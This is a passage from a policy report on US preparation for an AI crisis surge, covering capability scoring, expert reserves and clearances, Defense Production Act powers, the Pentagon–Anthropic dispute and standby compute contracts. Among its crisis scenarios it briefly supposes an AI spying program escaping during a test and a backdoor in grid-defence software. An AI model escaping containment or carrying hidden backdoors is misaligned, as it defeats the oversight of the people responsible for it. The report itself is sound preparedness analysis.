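3. They ask three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. They apply a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and its side effects are not severe. Other rules count only decisive capabilities, or only the worst scenarios.

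The planner can change strategy without collecting new ratings. In a pilot, the ability to mobilize institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Mobilizing institutions met that rule in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32 percent, the highest share. Governments usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, so most would need work in advance.

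The evidence is limited because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the scoring themselves. They say their rankings are tentative. Their method also deliberately leaves out triggers.

In the scenario "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities turned out to be indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap or winning the race isn't an emergency response problem. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because a race lasts months or years and depends on compute and research, which a list of crisis powers barely covers. The method is more useful for identifying low-cost preparations that help in any AI emergency, such as deciding which agency leads and knowing whom to call.

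### Nine kinds of expert

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, which LawAI published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA in November 2025, is about which outside experts the government should call on in a crisis. It covers seven imagined crises, including a stolen model, a hidden backdoor in the software that defends the power grid, and an AI spying program that escapes during a test. In each, the government would need outside experts within days or weeks.

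An appendix sorts the experts into nine types. Three would matter most in a surge. Model evaluators could judge how capable a rival's system is, security engineers could protect American models from theft, and hardware and monitoring engineers could keep models running safely on unfamiliar machines. The other six research safety, study interactions among many AI systems, defend against tampering, protect applications from abuse, trace corrupted data, and check systems against official standards. None of the nine has the job of making models more capable, so a reserve of these people could tell a government what is happening and help it deploy AI safely, but could not carry out a capability surge.

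The government employs few of the people a surge would need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had just over 20 staff when the researchers wrote. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in a 2024 recruiting sprint, but some have since left.

### Hiring and clearance

The researchers compared the federal hiring rules and picked out three that skip the usual competition for jobs.

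| Route | Who is eligible | Pay | Main limit | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Home employer and agency can split it | Excludes for-profit companies | 3–6 months, up to a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Capped at about $163,000 a year in 2025, or waived | No work that regular staff already do | Can be fast, but internal reviews slow it |
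| Schedule A | Mostly anyone | Government pays in full | The emergency version lasts 30 days, renewable once | Weeks or months |

The first route doesn't reach the companies that have most of the expertise. The emergency version of Schedule A is the quickest, and the researchers think an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks, but its limit of 60 days in a year is short for a surge. Agencies can also use contractors. A new umbrella contract usually takes several months or more to set up, after which an agency can place an order under it in weeks, or in one to two months at worst.

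Security clearance takes longer than any of this. A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies let holders do little with one. Illegal drug use in the past year, including marijuana that is legal under state law, often disqualifies an applicant. Non-citizens are ineligible, and they received 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

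In the timing test's starting example, noticing the warning, deciding to surge and gathering resources took a total of six months. An expert whose Top Secret clearance process began on the day of the warning would probably not have the clearance by then. Nearly all the recommendations therefore amount to doing the paperwork early.

### A reserve of cleared experts

The most ambitious of the six recommendations is a National AI Reserve Corps. A program office would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, obtain their clearances in advance and call them up in a crisis. Between call-ups, they would keep their ordinary jobs, which would also keep their skills current. Under the proposal, they would train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside AI conferences that many of them attend anyway.

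Reservists would serve as "special government employees", a status for people who work no more than 130 days a year. It lets them keep their outside salary and relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules, but it doesn't lift the criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own finances. The ban would be awkward in a surge, when one of the first questions might be which company's model the government should run, and the people best able to answer hold shares in the companies being considered.

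The Institute for Law & AI and its partners leave open which part of the government should house the corps. The White House has prestige but little operating capacity, and the Energy Department has scientists but isn't an emergency service. The Department of Homeland Security has the emergency powers, but several researchers at leading AI companies said in interviews that they would be less willing to join a program it ran. CAISI knows the field but is very small.

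The other five recommendations are more modest:

- Each agency would list the AI security experts it already has.
- Agencies would add crisis clauses to existing contracts and keep some contractors on retainer.
- Congress would create a dedicated hiring authority, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies.
- Agencies would speed up clearances and agree on how to treat past drug use.
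- Agencies would hire recruiters who can tell a good AI specialist from a bad one.

The researchers think agencies could finish some of this, including the inventories and the contract changes, within months and without new laws. They doubt that any single measure would be enough, except possibly the corps.

### Would the companies let them go?

In a surge, the companies would be short of the same security staff the government was asking for, because they would be training or deploying models at full speed and guarding them against theft. An employer can end an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act at any time, and the researchers expect some to do so when a crisis makes the expert more valuable to them. One academic they interviewed said that universities can be reluctant to release staff even in ordinary times with plenty of notice. The protections proposed for reservists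 resemble those of military reservists, so they would help someone who wants to serve, but they would do less to stop an employer from persuading a key engineer to stay.

Leading AI companies employ hundreds of people on safety and security, and a government that needs advice might want only a few from each for some weeks. It could take more from the federally funded research centers, whose staff more often hold clearances already and whose absence wouldn't slow a training run. This works for judging the threat and for planning. It works less well if the government wants the particular dozen people who understand a company's newest model, because the company can't spare them.

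It would be better to leave the engineers at their companies, working on the models, and have government officials go to them. Giving engineers security clearances in advance would let officials brief them there. Fist and colleagues would go further and station CAISI staff inside the leading AI companies, so that the government would already know the main projects and the people running them. They want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and their institute has proposed a staff of 184. That is a large increase for a small office, but the annual funding is less than half of what one 100-megawatt data center can earn in a month.

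## The Defense Production Act and AI companies

Once officials know what they need, they have to get companies to provide it. Where the government has no contract in place, its main legal tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA). The law works well for getting an existing product sooner, but less well for getting something a company doesn't sell. Congress also let most of it lapse for six weeks in 2025.

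Congress modeled the DPA on Second World War emergency statutes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a history of the law, says the original act also let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods and fix wages and prices. Congress later let those powers lapse, so a president can't use the DPA today to seize a data center. Only Titles I, III and VII remain.

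### Rated orders

Title I lets the president give national defense orders priority over others. Presidents have delegated this authority to federal departments, and a Commerce Department regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, sets the procedure. An order given priority, called a rated order, must support a program approved by the Pentagon, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The law's definition of "national defense" includes energy, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as the military, so an AI program to defend the power grid could qualify.

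A rated order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the recipient must follow the regulation. Most rated orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of commercial orders. Orders for the few programs that the Pentagon's leaders consider most urgent carry a DX rating, which puts them ahead of DO orders.

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though in an emergency it may have only hours. It must deliver accepted orders on time, even if commercial customers have to wait, and it can't charge the government more than it charges those customers. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

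The rating then passes down the supply chain. If the Pentagon places a rated order for a cluster of AI servers, the server maker must put the same rating on its own orders for the chips, network switches and power supplies, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. The government doesn't need to know who the suppliers are. However, an American rating doesn't bind foreign suppliers, such as a chip factory in Taiwan.

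If filling a rated order makes a company miss a commercial commitment, it doesn't owe the customer damages. Willfully refusing a rated order can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for this industry, since a data center earning $200 million a month takes in $10,000 about every two minutes. The prison term matters more, as does the government's ability to ask a court to enforce the order.

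The simplest use of the Act for AI is to give the government priority in buying a model that a company already sells. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers this power well established, and agencies regularly use it for defense purchases, including software. A rated order could also put the government ahead of commercial buyers for cloud time, or ahead of Microsoft and Meta for the next shipment of Nvidia chips.

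This suits a deployment surge, but a capability surge would run into a less familiar exception in the regulation. A company may refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders, but only up to the quantity or share it sold. An AI developer that uses a large cluster solely to train its own models could argue that it has never sold time on that cluster. A cloud company that rents out 30 percent of its chips and trains on the rest could offer the government only the 30 percent. The Commerce Department could override either refusal, but a dispute over the exception could delay the surge.

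Rated orders are also poorly suited to preparing in advance, because the regulation forbids agencies to use them to order more than they need or to get delivery earlier than they need it. An agency would have to justify a reserve of chips as a present requirement, and the possibility that China might race is a weak justification when commercial customers are waiting for the same chips.

### Allocation

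Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate. A rated order concerns one purchase, while an allocation divides up the supply. The Commerce Department's regulation provides for three kinds of allocation. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity in anticipation of rated orders. A directive requires it to do something or stop doing it. An allotment caps how much of a scarce resource anyone may use for a given purpose.

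A set-aside is close to what a surge would need. If the Commerce Department ordered each large cloud company to hold a tenth of its AI chips ready for defense work, officials could place rated orders against that tenth without arguing over each one. But officials have little practice with allocations. The government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and two administrations redirected medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that governments have otherwise barely used the allocation power since Korea.

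The president must make two findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, which advanced AI chips probably are. The second is that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt the market so badly that people suffer "appreciable hardship". In effect, the president must conclude that rationing would hurt civilians less than taking what the military needs. That might be true if the government wanted a third of the year's chips and its rated orders all went to the same few suppliers. It would be hard to show for a few thousand chips.

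The restriction covers a "material", and a chip is plainly one. Cloud computing looks more like a service, which the law defines separately, so a government lawyer could argue that officials may ration cloud time without making either finding. No court has had reason to decide the question.

### Loans, purchases and promises to buy

Title III provides money to expand supply. The government can guarantee a private loan, lend directly, pay subsidies, buy goods or commit to buying them later. A purchase commitment suits a manufacturer that would build a plant if it were sure of a customer. Before buying or committing to buy, the president must find, among other things, that the item is essential to national defense and that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help.

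According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchases and commitments totaling more than $50 million for one shortfall also need an act of Congress. The president can waive some of the conditions in a national emergency, but not the need for appropriated money. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The DPA's fund may carry over no more than $750 million in unobligated money from one year to the next.

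$750 million equals about nine hours of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at this year's rate. The Pentagon requested far more for fiscal 2027, about $30.4 billion, or roughly two weeks of the companies' spending. The largest items were critical chemicals ($6.8 billion), strategic materials ($6.4 billion) and missiles and munitions ($5.6 billion).

The government could use Title III to buy AI chips for itself. Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* notes that Joel Dodge has proposed this as a way to equip a public cloud. To make the required finding about industry, a president would have to argue that companies spending over $700 billion a year can't be expected to provide AI hardware in time. The argument is easier for parts whose shortage delays everyone, such as large transformers, and President Trump's April 2026 determinations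 on energy supply were of that sort. Money for a new factory would help in a surge only if the government had paid it years earlier.

### Agreements among rivals, and the power to ask

Competing companies that divide up work or share plans risk breaking antitrust law. Title VII allows voluntary agreements to coordinate company actions that might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law, according to The Conference Board, a business research group.

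The president first determines that conditions may threaten national defense or preparations for it. A federal agency then brings the companies together to draft an agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that act within the agreement can use it as a defense if someone sues them. Trump's June 2026 memo on munitions began this process, and its reference to "systemic constraints" appears to be the required determination. Missile makers that depend on the same few suppliers of rocket motors could gain from agreeing whose orders are filled first.

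Setting up a voluntary agreement can be slow. The pandemic agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency. In the timing test, that is longer than the whole gathering stage of the starting example. But the section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, and officials can negotiate an agreement before a crisis.

AI developers might use a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act to share reports of attacks on their systems, to divide defensive work (one company's models checking banking software while another's check hospital software), or to pool chips for a single training run. The first two uses seem realistic. The third would require each company to trust its closest competitors with its most valuable methods, and an antitrust defense doesn't address that worry. The government also can't force any company to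 join.

Title VII also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that required AI companies to report on their training activities, tests for dangerous behavior and model weights (the numbers that make up a model). Republicans called the order overreach, and the Trump administration rescinded it.

A surge planner would want different facts, such as how many chips each company has, where they are, what they are running and how quickly the company could free them up. The Pentagon asked weapons makers for comparable estimates on its old planning forms, and GAO found the voluntary answers unreliable. Under Title VII, officials could require answers, audit some of them and penalize false ones. That would at least produce a reliable count of the chips, though a company's guess about an untried handover could still be wrong.

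Title VII also authorizes a volunteer pool of industry executives whom the government could call into service for national defense. This pool resembles the proposed corps of cleared AI experts. The authority is decades old, so an agency that wanted to enroll cloud managers would have a legal basis to start from.

### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026. The undisputed facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses".

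Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that existing law hadn't been written with AI surveillance in mind. Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

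On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or might instead invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

The administration chose the first course and didn't issue a DPA order. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and a formal risk designation followed on March 3. OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first action, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

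Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement statutes. It won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had violated its right to a hearing. Lin treated the DPA threat as evidence against the government because it implied that the company was essential to national security, days before the Pentagon declared it a danger. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation.

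Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was 2 to 1 and that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

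The dispute was still unresolved nine months after it began, and neither court had to decide whether the DPA could have compelled Anthropic to do anything.

### What Title I could compel

Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, argued that the answer depends on what the government demands. The law is clear if the government wants the same product as other customers, only sooner, but two other demands raise harder legal questions.

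One possible demand is for Claude without the contractual limits. The government would argue that the model is unchanged, that only the terms of sale differ, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would argue that its limits are part of the product and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The Commerce Department's regulation helps Anthropic a little because it lets a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but the department can override that. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language tilted the dispute toward the government.

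The other is a retrained model with its safety training removed, which looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the DPA lets them make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily produce. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to say so clearly. Courts have lately been sympathetic to that kind of argument. Under the major questions doctrine, they doubt that ambiguous wording gives an agency vast power, and the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

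The government could reply that the DPA's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item. But when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute than the DPA. Courts also haven't settled whether training a model is a form of expression. If they decide it is, forced retraining could violate the First Amendment.

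The table compares these demands with others that a surge might involve. The ratings for the Title I demands on a model are based on Rozenshtein's analysis, and the rest on the provisions described above.

| What the government wants | Power | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| An existing model or cloud service ahead of other customers | Priority (Title I) | Well established |
| Chips ahead of commercial buyers | Priority (Title I) | Strong for American suppliers |
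| A share of every cloud company's chips | Allocation (Title I) | Broad wording, little practice |
| An existing model without the company's usage limits | Priority or allocation (Title I) | Contested, perhaps leaning to the government |
| A retrained or entirely new model | Compelled contract (Title I) | Doubtful |
| Chips for the government to own | Purchase (Title III) | Clear, but limited by money and Congress |
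| Rival companies working together | Voluntary agreement (Title VII) | Clear, if the companies agree |
| A count of each company's chips | Information power (Title VII) | Good, with an AI precedent |

The well-established part of the law may be enough for a deployment surge. In a capability surge, the government would be asking for a model that doesn't exist yet, which is the demand with the least legal support. Even a favorable ruling wouldn't help much, because a court that orders a company to accept a contract can't make its researchers have good ideas, and they could quit.

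Legal uncertainty would not necessarily cause long delays. Rozenshtein expects that the criminal penalties would lead a company facing a formal order to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. The government would therefore get its computing time at once unless a judge blocked it. Officials may also find the threat of an order more useful than a court ruling. Baker observes that the availability of a power can provide enough leverage to get a result through consultation.

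That leverage has limits, as Anthropic's refusal showed. The company was willing to lose its government business, and the government hurt itself by giving up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon could manage without it in peacetime because other suppliers were available. During a surge, one company might be well ahead of the others, and a dispute over terms would then do far more damage.

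### Lapses and short extensions

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and those parts lapsed on September 30, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) dates the funding law that revived them to November 12. During those six weeks, the president could not use the DPA to issue new rated orders, allocate supplies or make Title III purchases. Much of the government was also shut down, so many of the officials who would have run a surge were furloughed.

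The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that survived because they don't expire, including those on voluntary agreements and protection from liability. The military also has an older power under the Selective Service Act to demand priority for its orders. But that power covers articles and materials for the military's own use, so it applies more clearly to ammunition than to cloud computing time for civilian agencies defending hospitals.

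The November law extended the DPA only to January 30, 2026. In December, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025) welcomed the inclusion of a renewal in the annual defense bill, and by February the DPA was set to expire on September 30. That month, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that a renewal of five or six years saves work later, while a stopgap gives members of Congress more time to consider changes.

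Congress passed another stopgap extension of the DPA. The Senate Appropriations Committee's early-August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill Congress advanced covered the DPA. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it in early September. At the start of December, the DPA had less than two weeks left.

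The same stopgap holds most programs at 2026 funding levels and stops the Pentagon from starting new production or raising production rates. The $30.4 billion request for the DPA will stay unapproved until Congress passes a full budget.

The act's main powers have been unavailable for about a tenth of the 14 months since they first expired, which gives a rough estimate of the risk that a warning would arrive during a gap. Congress could probably revive the law within days if the danger were obvious. But a surge hedge is meant for ambiguous warnings, and members who had read the same uncertain intelligence as the president might not hurry. Officials can reduce the risk by placing contracts and negotiating voluntary agreements while the law is in force.

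### The bill to rewrite the law

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received its language as a possible amendment to the defense authorization bill. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

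The bill's most important change for a surge is that, as the Congressional Research Service reads it, a president could invoke Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Today a president need only consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense.

The emergency condition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) may apply only to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, because it appears in the subsection on those controls, next to the two findings about scarcity and hardship. On that reading, the Pentagon could still issue an ordinary rated order for a batch of servers without an emergency, but rationing chips across the economy would need one. The bill also deletes "or appropriate" from the general test, so every order would have to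 be necessary. Congress should clarify whether the emergency condition covers all orders, because a contractor with a profitable commercial order to protect would have reason to exploit the ambiguity.

Either version would be easy to satisfy on paper. A president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and President Biden declared one in 2023 over rivals' progress in AI and other sensitive technologies to restrict American investment in China. The larger drawback is that the government has to publish an emergency proclamation, so the rival would learn that a surge was under way before any chips had changed hands. Requiring an emergency also fits poorly with small early steps, such as a few rated orders for secure servers after a second warning sign, because a president might hesitate to declare one over evidence that justified only those steps.

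The bill would make several other changes that bear on AI:

- Officials could control the civilian market in a material for no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. A program to ration chips would end after about 18 months.
- The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise to $100,000, or about 22 minutes of the same data center's revenue.
- Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I.
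- Title III purchases above the threshold, which would double to $100 million, would need notice to Congress but no longer a separate act.
- The DPA fund could carry over $2 billion instead of $750 million.
- The government could not use the law to acquire 15 percent or more of a company's shares, and could buy shares only if the company couldn't raise the money privately on reasonable terms.

The Title III changes would help a government prepare by letting officials commit larger sums without waiting for legislation. The limits on Title I would somewhat restrict a government that expected to rely on emergency powers, but would have little effect on one that paid for capacity in advance.

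### Whether the law has outgrown its purpose

The DPA has wide support, but there is also wide unease about how presidents use it. In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law made for wartime mobilization into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries by stretching the meaning of national defense. Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning* made the same complaint about the Biden administration, which used Title III for clean energy.

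Critics can also point to recent spending. On October 8 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on the latest award, for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. A refinery can matter to an army, and the law's definition of national defense includes fuel supply. But one could make a similar case for almost any large industry, and party allegiance is a poor way to judge which cases are valid.

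Supporters of the DPA argue that no other statute does the same things as quickly. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, calls it important for bringing supply chains home and responding to emergencies, and Republicans on the House committee voted unanimously to keep it. The best evidence for their side is the pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations both used the DPA to prioritize vaccine contracts and pay for medical supplies.

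Cecire (2025) takes a middle position, concluding that the DPA is useful and has become central to industrial policy, but that the government applies it inconsistently and with little coordination. It suggests a permanent office and a clearer line between emergency and routine use. Routine use has some value for a surge, because rated orders work only if contractors know what to do when one arrives, and they know because they see them constantly. If Congress confined all of Title I to emergencies, officials and suppliers would have to learn the paperwork during a crisis.

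The energy awards are harder to defend as practice, and they endanger the part of the law a surge would depend on. Each contested award gives Congress a reason to prefer another short extension. AI companies that have watched officials reward allies and threaten a critic may also be slower to volunteer information about their chips.

Staffing may matter as much as any of this. The Hudson Institute's Nadia Schadlow reports that the Pentagon's DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects, and that other agencies' contracting offices are few and scattered. In a surge, those offices would have to write rated orders specifying which chips in which data centers to use, how to connect them and whose model to run on them.

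## Standby contracts with AI and cloud companies

Officials will be slow if they have to choose data centers and write orders in the middle of a crisis. A standby contract settles those details in advance, which saved three months in the timing test's hypothetical example. Whether a real contract would save that much depends heavily on what the company does with the promised capacity between emergencies. Standby contracts with U.S. airlines and vaccine plants have had very different results.

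### How airlines pledge their planes

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which Carroll proposes as a model for data centers, grew out of the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, when military and civilian planes supplied West Berlin during a Soviet blockade. President Harry Truman then used the new Defense Production Act to create a lasting emergency airlift program. The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021) dates the founding agreement between the Defense and Commerce departments to December 1951. The program is legally based on the act's allocation power, but airlines join by signing a contract. They keep their planes in ordinary service and pledge to supply some of them, with crews, when the military calls.

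In September 2022 the Civil Reserve Air Fleet had 25 airlines and 450 aircraft, of which 268 could cross oceans. An airline that joins the international part must pledge at least 40 percent of its suitable passenger planes and 15 percent of its suitable cargo planes, according to Air Mobility Command, the Air Force branch that uses them. It must also keep four complete crews for each plane.

The military can activate the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war in one region, and Stage III for national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command activates the fleet with the defense secretary's approval, but only after asking for volunteers and finding too few. Airlines then have 24 to 72 hours to have planes and crews ready, depending on the stage, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a fact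 sheet updated in March 2025.

This has happened three times. The first activation was on August 17, 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The airlines provided 62 percent of the Air Force's passenger capacity and 27 percent of its cargo capacity in that war, according to an Air Mobility Command report quoted by Coffee or Die, a military news site. The second activation was for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

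The third activation, on August 22, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, was a Stage I activation of 18 planes from six airlines, or 4 percent of the fleet. Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* reports that flights began the next day. The planes stayed out of Kabul and carried evacuees onward from bases elsewhere, which freed military planes for the dangerous part of the route.

In return for their pledges, the airlines get the military's peacetime charter business. The Congressional Research Service (2006) put those contracts at $3.8 billion for fiscal years 1998 to 2002. Under the current charter contract, which dates from October 2024, the government has committed about $1.18 billion, according to HigherGov's procurement database entry *CRAF International Charter Airlift Services*. In the early 1990s, according to GAO's *Military Airlift*, the military set prices by averaging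 the airlines' costs and adding a return on investment. It paid the same rates in an emergency as in peacetime, so the airlines couldn't raise prices in a crisis and the government knew roughly what a call-up would cost.

The military also has good reason to believe the planes will fly. An airline must show a year of comparable commercial service before it can bid, and military pilots and mechanics then inspect its aircraft, training and maintenance. Officials review each airline every six months. The pledged planes carry paying customers every day, so airlines find most faults long before an emergency.

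The reserve can be no better than the commercial fleet it draws on. Aviation Week's *USAF* reported in November 2026 that the Air Force's airlift chief fears a shortage of new widebody jets could make the reserve less dependable.

### The vaccine plants that stood ready

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, American manufacturers made an effective vaccine, but it was not widely available until the virus had already spread. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) contracted with three sites to supply vaccine faster in a future pandemic: a plant in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions, a Novartis plant in North Carolina and a new facility at Texas A&M University. The contracts called for at least 50 million doses within four months of a flu pandemic. The government spent about $400 million on buildings, equipment and training, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*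 (2023).

HHS then gave the plants very little work. Before Covid-19, it placed six orders totaling $33 million, about $4 million a year, while officials estimated that keeping one facility ready cost $30–60 million a year. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the sites used none of their available capacity and the third used 7 percent. Drug companies could have rented the space, but officials at two sites said the companies feared the government would push them out in an emergency. HHS avoided formally declaring the sites ready, because it would then have owed them payments it couldn't afford. The North Carolina plant left the program in 2018.

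In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract, most of it to reserve capacity for Covid vaccines. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021) put the reservation fee at $27 million a month, which the government owed whether or not the plant made anything. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservation itself cost the company very little.

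Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found in April 2020 that workers lacked training and that the plant was poorly laid out to prevent contamination. Emergent began commercial production in late July anyway. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found signs of contamination in a batch of its vaccine. Emergent had mixed material from the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, which it was making in the same plant. Production stopped from April to July. Emergent later told the FDA that the sudden increase in production had strained its equipment as the plant "operated at full capacity for the first time".

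*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a later staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, counted nearly 400 million doses lost to quality failures. By August, the Select Subcommittee (2022) had raised the total to 525 million. However, the FDA released more than 180 million doses made before the shutdown. HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying $330 million.

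Democratic staff keen to blame the Trump administration wrote the House reports, but the nonpartisan GAO and HHS's own review both concluded that the lack of regular work had kept the sites from learning to produce at scale. Emergent was also at fault, because its managers ignored repeated warnings and employees removed quality-hold tags from vaccine containers just before an FDA visit.

The Texas A&M site, which had also been mostly idle, did better. *Texas A&M Vaccine Manufacturing Contract*, an account by the nonprofit KEI of the site's $265 million award in July 2020, says a plant could be refitted for Covid vaccines in five months or less. Five months would still be longer than the whole gathering stage in the timing test's starting example.

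The comparison is mostly encouraging for AI because companies use commercial data centers constantly, as airlines use their planes, and know how to keep them running. A contract that gives the government a right to use these busy machines is therefore both safer and cheaper than one that pays a company to keep machines idle. But a surge might also require companies to do unfamiliar work, such as running secret projects, and for that the vaccine plants are the closer comparison.

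### What Washington has agreed so far

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Pentagon to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The plan set a goal, and officials would still need contracts, regulations or a new law to give the military an enforceable right to that access. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025) incorrectly described the plan as granting it.

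The most prominent agreements since then came on May 1, 2026, when the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement covers "lawful operational use" on networks that hold secret and more sensitive data. It does not specify an amount of computing power, a response time or any emergency priority.

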